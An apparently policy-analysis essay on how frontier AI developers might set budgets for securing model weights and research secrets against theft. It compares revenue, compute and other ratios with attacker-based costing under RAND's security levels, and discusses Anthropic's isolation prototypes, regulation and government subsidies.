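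Anthropic clearly thinks its techniques are worth protecting. It let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But for the published version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the cuts were aimed at information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

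A good reply to this objection is that researchers need computers to discover techniques. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, where "compute" means the part used for research. If a developer quadruples its research computing and keeps the same researchers, progress speeds up by 87%. So compute does partly track the production of secrets, although in this example the security budget would quadruple while the pace of discovery would not quite double.

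Security has to be ready before a model exists, because someone can copy the weights on the day training ends. Under either yardstick, a budget based on last year's accounts would be too small for a fast-growing developer to have that security ready in time. One percent of Anthropic's revenue was $46 million in 2025, but by the third quarter of 2026 it was running at $680 million a year, almost 15 times as much. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* estimated Anthropic's 2025 compute spending at $6.8 billion. One percent of that was $68 million, compared with about $395 million a year by the third quarter of 2026, nearly six times as much.

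Signed contracts solve much of this. Anthropic has committed to pay $69.8 billion in the 12 months to September 2027, which is 77% more than its current yearly rate of spending on compute. Its security team could plan for that growth now. Anthropic can also forecast its revenue, but much less certainly than a bill it has agreed to pay.

A security budget tied to compute spending is more stable than one tied to revenue, because customers can leave at any time while the contracts for computers stay in force. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) treats this mismatch as a financial risk, but it is also a security risk if the security budget depends on revenue. A developer that lost half its sales to a rival could halve its security spending while holding the same model weights, and the layoffs that followed might well create some angry insiders.

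Compute spending moves with the price of chips. The Information has reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. If security budgets were a fixed share of compute spending, a 30% fall in rates would cut a developer's security budget by 30% even if it rented the same machines. Higher prices would raise the budget in the same way. Anthropic spent $5 billion in the third quarter on short-term compute, which costs significantly more than compute bought under long contracts. If the premium was 50%, it raised the quarter's compute bill by about $1.7 billion, or a fifth. The premium helps explain why compute rose from 48% of revenue in the previous quarter to 58%, the figure in Dina's *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (2026).

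Counting chips instead of dollars would avoid this. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew from the equivalent of 103,000 H100 chips in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025. If OpenAI had spent an arbitrary $200 on security for each of these, its security budget would have risen from $21 million to $340 million, whatever the chips cost. But outsiders can only estimate the number of chips, with wide margins of error.

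The main danger with either yardstick is that developers will define it in their own favor, since no sensible company would turn down $100 in sales or computing to avoid spending $1 on security. Revenue leaves some room for this. If a developer sells through a cloud company that keeps $20 of every $100, its revenue could be $100 or $80 depending on the contract and the accounting rules, though auditors at least check which figure it uses.

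Compute spending has no standard definition, so a developer could include or leave out networking, electricity, staff who run the data centers, and free computing from a partner. Announced contract values are even less reliable, because they may be far more than the company has to pay. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* describes a deal in which Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, up to $45 billion in total. Either side can leave with 90 days' notice, so the firm commitment is closer to $4 billion.

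Compute spending is hard to compare even among AI developers, because it depends on whether they rent or own their chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) separates the computing that a developer uses from what it owns, since some developers mostly rent. Suppose one company buys chips for $10 billion and another rents identical ones for $3.5 billion a year. The buyer's compute spending in the first year is $10 billion if an analyst counts cash, or $2 billion if its accountants spread the cost over five years. A security budget equal to 1% of compute spending could therefore be $100 million or $20 million for the buyer and $35 million for the renter. Google's spending would be even harder to compare, because it designs its own chips and shares data centers between its AI models and its other products.

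Share of revenue is far easier to compare across sectors, but that doesn't make the comparison fair. A grocery chain and a software company with equal sales have very different amounts to protect.

### Fixed costs spoil any constant percentage

Like the companies in the IANS survey, an AI developer has baseline security costs that barely depend on its size. Suppose these costs are $40 million a year and all other security spending equals 0.3% of compute spending. The $40 million is about what 33 security employees and their tools cost in the middle estimate for Anthropic.

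| Compute spending | Cost of adequate security | Share of compute | Budget under a flat 1% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $41.5 million | 8.3% | $5 million |
| $5 billion | $55 million | 1.1% | $50 million |
| $40 billion | $160 million | 0.4% | $400 million |

Under the flat rule, the middle developer happens to spend the right amount, but the small one spends only an eighth of what it needs and the large one spends two and a half times what it needs. A revenue rule would produce the same kind of errors, and the shortfall would be worse for a small developer with few sales.

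The large developer may not be overspending, because the calculation assumes that all three developers face the same attackers. A company that spends $40 billion on compute is more likely to have the best model, and so to attract the top operations of the most capable states. Its fixed costs might then be several hundred million dollars rather than $40 million. The case against a flat percentage is therefore stronger for small developers than for large ones.

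The obvious fix is a minimum in dollars plus a small percentage, which would stop a laboratory without sales from spending only $50,000. But choosing the minimum requires working out which attackers the laboratory must stop and what the defenses cost, and the percentage then matters much less.

### Research spending, staff and company value

Research spending may be the best single denominator for judging how well a standalone developer protects its weights and secrets. It includes the pay of the people who invent the techniques, excludes the cost of serving customers, and can be measured before the developer has any sales. US-listed companies also have to disclose it in audited accounts. The main weakness is that Google's and Meta's figures include research on other products, such as phones and headsets. Stock pay also distorts the figures, because a rising share price can increase research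 spending even when the company does no additional research.

The share of staff who work on security is less sensitive to chip prices and sales than either spending ratio. Anthropic's workforce grew nearly sixfold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, much more slowly than its revenue. The staff share fails as a yardstick for small developers, however. A laboratory of 100 people that followed Anthropic's 5–10% forecast would have five to ten security staff, enough to keep only one or two on duty at all times.

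In theory, company value is the closest measure of what the owners could lose, because investors pay for unreleased models and secret techniques as well as current sales. But it swings too much to be a practical yardstick. By Sacra's figures, investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025 and $1.5 trillion in November 2026, so a security budget set at 0.1% of company value would have grown from $183 million to $1.5 billion in 14 months.

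OpenAI first sought a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion for its latest funding round, then lowered its target to $1.25 trillion, according to 金融界's *一年狂“烧”450亿美元！OpenAI甩出安全大模型* (2026). A security budget set at 0.1% of valuation would have fallen by $150 million as a result. Investors also disagree about valuations. One investor with shares in both companies told the Financial Times, in a remark Dina quoted, that they "do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another".

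### Has anyone proposed such a ratio?

No one appears to have published a proposal that AI developers spend a fixed share of revenue or compute on security, although one could easily have gone unnoticed in a policy paper. Anthropic's figure of 5–10% of employees was a forecast for its own staffing, not a target for the industry.

People have proposed spending ratios for AI safety work instead. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use.

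Anthropic has gone furthest in measuring the share of compute spent on one kind of work. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to see how developers divide their computing power. The company estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research computing in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The same measure for security would be less useful, because guards and background checks use almost no computing power.

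A developer that promised a share of its compute for security would have to say which year's compute it meant. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to a safety team over four years. In May 2024, Fortune reported that the team had never received it. If the pledge covered roughly the 103,000 chips' worth of computing that OpenAI had in 2023, keeping it would have given the team only 1.2% of what the company had two years later.

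## Can a budget be set from the attacker and the asset instead of from a ratio?

A budget can be set this way, but only roughly when the attacker is a state. A developer can decide which attackers it has to stop, list the defenses it lacks and add up their cost, much as the US nuclear weapons laboratories do with their design basis threat. But no one appears to have published a full estimate of what it would cost to stop the most capable states, and if the defenses slow research, the delay may cost a developer more than the defenses themselves.

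### From an attacker to a budget

A developer first names the strongest attacker it wants to stop and the asset that attacker would be after, and it may need to do this separately for different assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at the fourth of RAND's five levels but its techniques only at the second, because it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. Models that never leave the company can also need more protection than those on sale. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, cites versions without safeguards and versions that researchers have trained to misbehave for study.

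The developer then picks the level of protection that should stop this attacker and compares what that level requires with the defenses it already has. It lists each missing defense with its cost, which should include the cost of any work the defense slows down. The table shows such a list, with invented costs, for the invented company from earlier, which has $10 billion in revenue, spends $200 million a year on security and now wants to move from SL3 to SL4.

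| Missing defense | One-time cost | Yearly cost | Where the yearly cost appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware that limits how fast data can leave the weight servers | $60 million | $10 million | Security budget |
| A team of 30 that hunts for unknown software flaws | – | $30 million | Security budget |
| Stricter vetting and monitoring of staff | $5 million | $20 million | Security budget |
| Encrypted memory that makes chips 2% slower | $40 million | $160 million | Compute bill |
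| Access limits that cost 3,000 researchers a tenth of their time | – | $180 million | Nowhere |
| Total | $105 million | $400 million | |

These defenses would cost $400 million a year, twice what the company spends on security now. Only $60 million of that would be in the security budget, raising it from 2.0% to 2.6% of revenue. The rest would be a larger compute bill and the cost of slower research.

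RAND generally advises companies to finish one security level before paying for the next, because costs rise steeply. But it advises starting early on anything that takes years, even if cheaper items remain.

Once the defenses are working, the company hires testers and gives them roughly the resources of the attacker it named. For SL3, RAND recommends an elite outside team with substantial funding, access to the company's designs and code, and permission to act as an insider. If the testers reach the weights, the company has found another gap and needs to estimate the cost of closing it. If they fail, that is only weak evidence that the weights are secure, because a system that falls to 30% of attacks would survive three independent tests about a third of the time.

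The company has to repeat the whole exercise regularly because attackers improve. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the time between discovering a software flaw and confirming a way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. Taking two weeks to install patches, which was fast enough in 2022, is now far too slow.

### What the attackers have to spend

RAND describes five categories of attacker by the resources behind a single operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted them in 2026 without changing the figures.

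| Attacker | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Their own hacking infrastructure |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure |
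| OC4: standard operations by leading state groups | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built over decades |

RAND puts insiders in the third category with crime syndicates because stopping either takes a similar level of investment. Insiders have far less money and expertise, but they already have access.

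The figures describe an operation's capability rather than exactly who carries it out. Mythos could turn a known flaw into a working attack for less than $2,000, so a few people with a good model may now be able to do what took ten professionals in 2024. A developer that planned only for attackers with the listed number of staff could underestimate smaller groups.

Anthropic might not be able to stop a standard state operation, even though the middle estimate of its security spending, $475 million a year, is nearly 50 times the operation's $10 million budget. RAND lists 38 ways to attack model weights, and a defender has to cover all of them, while an attacker may need only a few. The $10 million also leaves out most of what the state has already spent on tools and access. If a state pays $500,000 to find a software flaw and uses it in ten operations, the flaw costs $50,000 per operation.

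States can also attack repeatedly. RAND thinks the most capable can run more than 100 standard operations a year. If each attempt on a developer had a 5% chance of success, ten independent attempts would have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. Some attacks need hardly any money. Experts told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that even amateurs could exploit leaked passwords and badly configured systems.

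The comparison is more useful for judging an attacker's motive. If a model cost $140 million to train, a $10 million operation to steal it pays off on average when its chance of success is above about 7%, ignoring any punishment. The comparison can also rule out very small budgets. A laboratory that spends $2 million a year on security can't employ the specialists that SL4 requires. Once a laboratory can afford those specialists, having a bigger budget than the attacker is little evidence that it is safe.

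### What is known about the cost of stopping states

Published estimates of how long it takes to reach a given security level are better than estimates of what it costs. *AI Security Priorities* estimates that developers could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private investment, but that SL5 would take at least five years and need active support from national security agencies.

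No dollar estimate for SL4 appears to be public. For SL5, an essay from IFP, a US think tank, puts the cost of full-scale secure data centers at "tens of billions". It was written by people who helped devise RAND's levels, but it doesn't explain the figure or separate security from the chips and buildings that a developer would buy anyway, so a developer can't set a security budget from it alone. If a secure data center costs $30 billion in total, the extra cost of security is about $2.7 billion if security made it 10% more expensive, and $10 billion if security made it 50% more expensive.

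RAND has become more optimistic since 2024, when it judged that no one could yet reach SL5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) concluded that builders could use proven technology to make SL5 facilities for running finished models. These would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use. It is harder to train new models or sell access to millions of customers at this level of security.

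The first draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* shows why the cost is so uncertain. It would require developers to keep weights in isolated enclaves, each inside a single facility, and staff would have to carry large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted drives. This could make it impractical to train one model across several data centers. The chips would need security features that take manufacturers years to develop, and the buildings would have to meet rules based on those for rooms that hold the most sensitive US intelligence.

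The SL5 Task Force, the group behind the draft, wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, faster than *AI Security Priorities* says is possible. Its aim is a little easier, because developers would only need to be ready to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that on the current path, developers will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

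IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* argues that building security into a data center from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and is sometimes the only option. A developer that expects to need SL5 in 2029 therefore has to pay for some of it in the buildings it is designing now, even if it never moves to that level.

### Anthropic's prototypes

Anthropic has said more publicly than any other developer about how it is trying to measure the cost of extreme security. In February 2026, it planned several ambitious security projects, including a very small copy of its research environment with isolated networks, limited remote connections and matching physical security. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the first phase was supposed to end by May 15 with a list of the necessary parts and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines.

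On May 5, Anthropic moved the deadline to September 30 to put people on broader security improvements first. It added that early discussions had left it "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within one to two years, by which time powerful AI might exist.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) reports the results as of October 19. The company had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to learn how much the environments would reduce productivity. It had also listed the controls it needed and begun putting them into production. It had not focused on corresponding physical security, "in favor of other work", but it planned to run models in isolated environments in the near future.

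The October update gives no figure for lost productivity and doesn't mention the analysis of costs and timelines. Anthropic shares an unredacted roadmap with its full-time employees and its board, so the figures may exist. Publishing even a rough figure, such as whether isolated researchers work 5% or 50% more slowly, would help other developers and regulators without telling attackers much.

Leaving physical security out of the prototypes made sense for a test of productivity, since isolation probably slows researchers more than guards and shielded walls do. But buildings are among the slowest and most expensive parts of SL5, so the prototypes can't show its full cost. In the same update, Anthropic added goals for physical security because it is building more of its own data centers. It wants to complete most of its wider list of improvements by July 2027.

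That may be late, because Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate or greatly speed up the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. A state would want to steal a model like that more than any other.

### The price of slower research

*Implications of the AI security gap*, a post by a member of the AI testing group Apollo Research, describes how strict security would change researchers' work. They would need approval to run experiments, see fewer of their colleagues' results and be unable to take large amounts of data out of the secure network. They might also have to do without their company's newest model as an assistant, which will matter more as models improve.

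The post argues that safety research could suffer more than other research because much of it depends on many people having access to the most powerful models. It gives no numbers, and it concludes that this harm is worth accepting.

Even a small slowdown in research would be expensive. More than half of the $8.9 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went to research and development, so it was spending at least $8.9 billion a year on research computing. If security made that research 10% less productive, the company would lose the equivalent of $890 million a year, nearly twice the middle estimate of its whole security budget. A slowdown of about 5% would cost as much as that budget, before counting researchers' pay.

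Construction delays are also costly. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a 100-megawatt US data center a year late costs more than $500 million over the center's life. The estimate isn't about security, but the cost would be the same if a security requirement caused the delay. At that rate, a three-month delay at a 1-gigawatt site would cost about $1.25 billion.

Developers can reduce these losses. RAND's experts disagreed about whether a company has to limit access to its weights to a few dozen people, but RAND thinks better software could ease the conflict between security and research. More researchers can keep working if they use a tool that lets them run experiments without copying the weights. Building that tool might raise the security budget while lowering the total cost of security.

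### Expected losses and legal duties

A company can also calculate the most it should spend on security from the probability of a theft and the loss it would cause. *Investing in Cybersecurity* explains the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb's rule that, under their assumptions, a firm should never spend more than 1/e, or about 37%, of its expected loss. If a theft would cost a developer $5 billion and has a 10% chance of happening without further protection, the expected loss is $500 million and the developer should spend at most $184 million. The best amount may be much lower. The rule assumes that each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before, which may not hold for an isolated network that protects nothing until it is finished. For model weights, both the probability and the loss are mostly guesses. The larger problem is that the company counts only its own loss.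 If the same theft would do another $45 billion of harm to other people, the expected loss to everyone is $5 billion and the maximum rises to $1.84 billion.

Laws can make developers take that wider harm into account, but the main ones so far require security measures or goals rather than a level of spending. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering by insiders or outsiders. A developer can make compliance easier by promising less in its framework. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, which is tiny compared with the cost of SL4 in the invented example.

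The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is closer to the attacker-based method. Developers can follow it voluntarily to show that they meet the AI Act's requirement of adequate cybersecurity. Each company that signs the safety and security chapter sets a "Security Goal", in which it names the attackers it means to stop. These must include at least insiders and outside groups without state backing. The company then adopts measures to meet the goal. An earlier draft made RAND's SL3 the minimum, but the final version leaves more of the choice to the company.

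RAND studied how governments enforce security standards in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and identified four essentials: capable institutions, clear requirements, compliance checks and penalties. SB 53 seems weakest on compliance checks, because it doesn't require anyone outside the company to test whether the security works.

### Can outsiders trust a budget built this way?

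The prices are uncertain enough to be a reasonable objection to this method. Experts disagree so much about SL4 and SL5 that one reviewer might list $100 million of gaps and another $1 billion. A ratio doesn't remove this uncertainty, and it produces a single number without anyone having to discuss which defenses the money buys. A developer with two very different lists can start with the items on both, and build small prototypes of the expensive ones, such as Anthropic's isolated environments, before deciding.

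The objection that companies choose their own attackers is harder to answer. IFP noted that Google DeepMind's plan at the time called for only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard has the much more demanding goal of stopping criminal groups from stealing models with similar dangers. Both companies could list their gaps honestly, pay to close them all and end up with very different protection. A developer that finds a gap too expensive to close can also stop planning for the attacker who would exploit it.

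Someone else therefore has to set at least the minimum. *Closing the AI Security Gap* estimates that today's leading developers are at roughly SL3 and proposes that they protect their riskier internal models against at least OC4, the standard operations of leading state groups. The proposal doesn't depend on the estimate of current security, which is an outsider's judgment. A regulator could specify which attacker each class of model must withstand and let the company find the cheapest way to do it.

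Ratios are easier for outsiders to check. If companies published comparable security totals, an investor could calculate the ratios without inspecting any servers, whereas publishing a full list of security gaps would help attackers.

The result of a CBEST-style test, described earlier for banks, can be almost as simple to publish. An outside body could report that testers with the resources of a crime syndicate had four months to reach the weights and failed, without saying how the servers work. Outsiders would learn more from this than from any spending figure. Passing should therefore be the standard, and the ratios should be a warning sign between tests. If a developer's compute spending tripled in a year while its security spending and staff stayed flat, a regulator could bring the next test forward. The developer might have a good explanation, such as automation, and the test would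 show whether it was true.

Companies could game these tests by tightening security for a few weeks, so only a handful of staff should know the date, as in CBEST. The tests would also be least reliable at measuring defences against the most capable attackers, because commercial testers can't intercept communications or recruit spies as a state can. IFP proposes that US intelligence and military agencies attack important AI systems every three months with the methods a foreign state would use. *AI Security Priorities* ranks standards for such tests as the second most cost-effective of its proposals, though several of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security tests to AI developers.

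### Who should pay to stop a state?

*AI Security Priorities* argues that governments should share the cost of measures that mainly protect national security, because the company paying for them gets only part of the benefit. It suggests direct funding for shared facilities, tax breaks, or government contracts for companies that reach a verified security level. The paper discloses that Irregular could also profit from this, but the reasoning holds regardless of that interest.

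There is a good case against subsidies. Developers choose to build models that states want to steal, and their shareholders keep the profits. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in September 2026, so it could pay even the extra $10 billion in the earlier example. Public money might replace what the company would have spent anyway.

Competition is a stronger reason for government to act than a lack of money. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that companies are unlikely to adopt SL4 or SL5 unless the government requires all of them to do it and helps them. If research slowed by 10% at every US developer, none would fall behind the others, though all could lose ground to foreign rivals. A common requirement could therefore remove much of the competitive disadvantage without a subsidy.

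Besides money, developers need some help that they can get only from governments. Governments have secret intelligence about who is planning an attack, testers with state-level tools, and legal powers to vet people more deeply than an employer can. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* leaves open whether private vetting could ever be good enough against the most capable states. Intelligence, testing and vetting would probably cost far less than a secure data center.

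It would be reasonable for developers to pay for protection up to SL4, which they can reach with private money, and for governments to provide intelligence, vetting and tests. Governments could share the cost of SL5 when they have their own reasons to want a model protected. IFP proposes that the government own the SL5 data centers and run them in partnership with companies, much like the national laboratories, so that taxpayers would own what they paid for.

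If a government subsidizes a company's own defenses, it should not just repay a share of the costs, because that rewards expensive security whether or not it works. It could instead offer a fixed sum, say $200 million, to any developer that passes a test against a state-level attacker. A company that spent $150 million and passed would keep the other $50 million, while one that spent $500 million and failed would get nothing.
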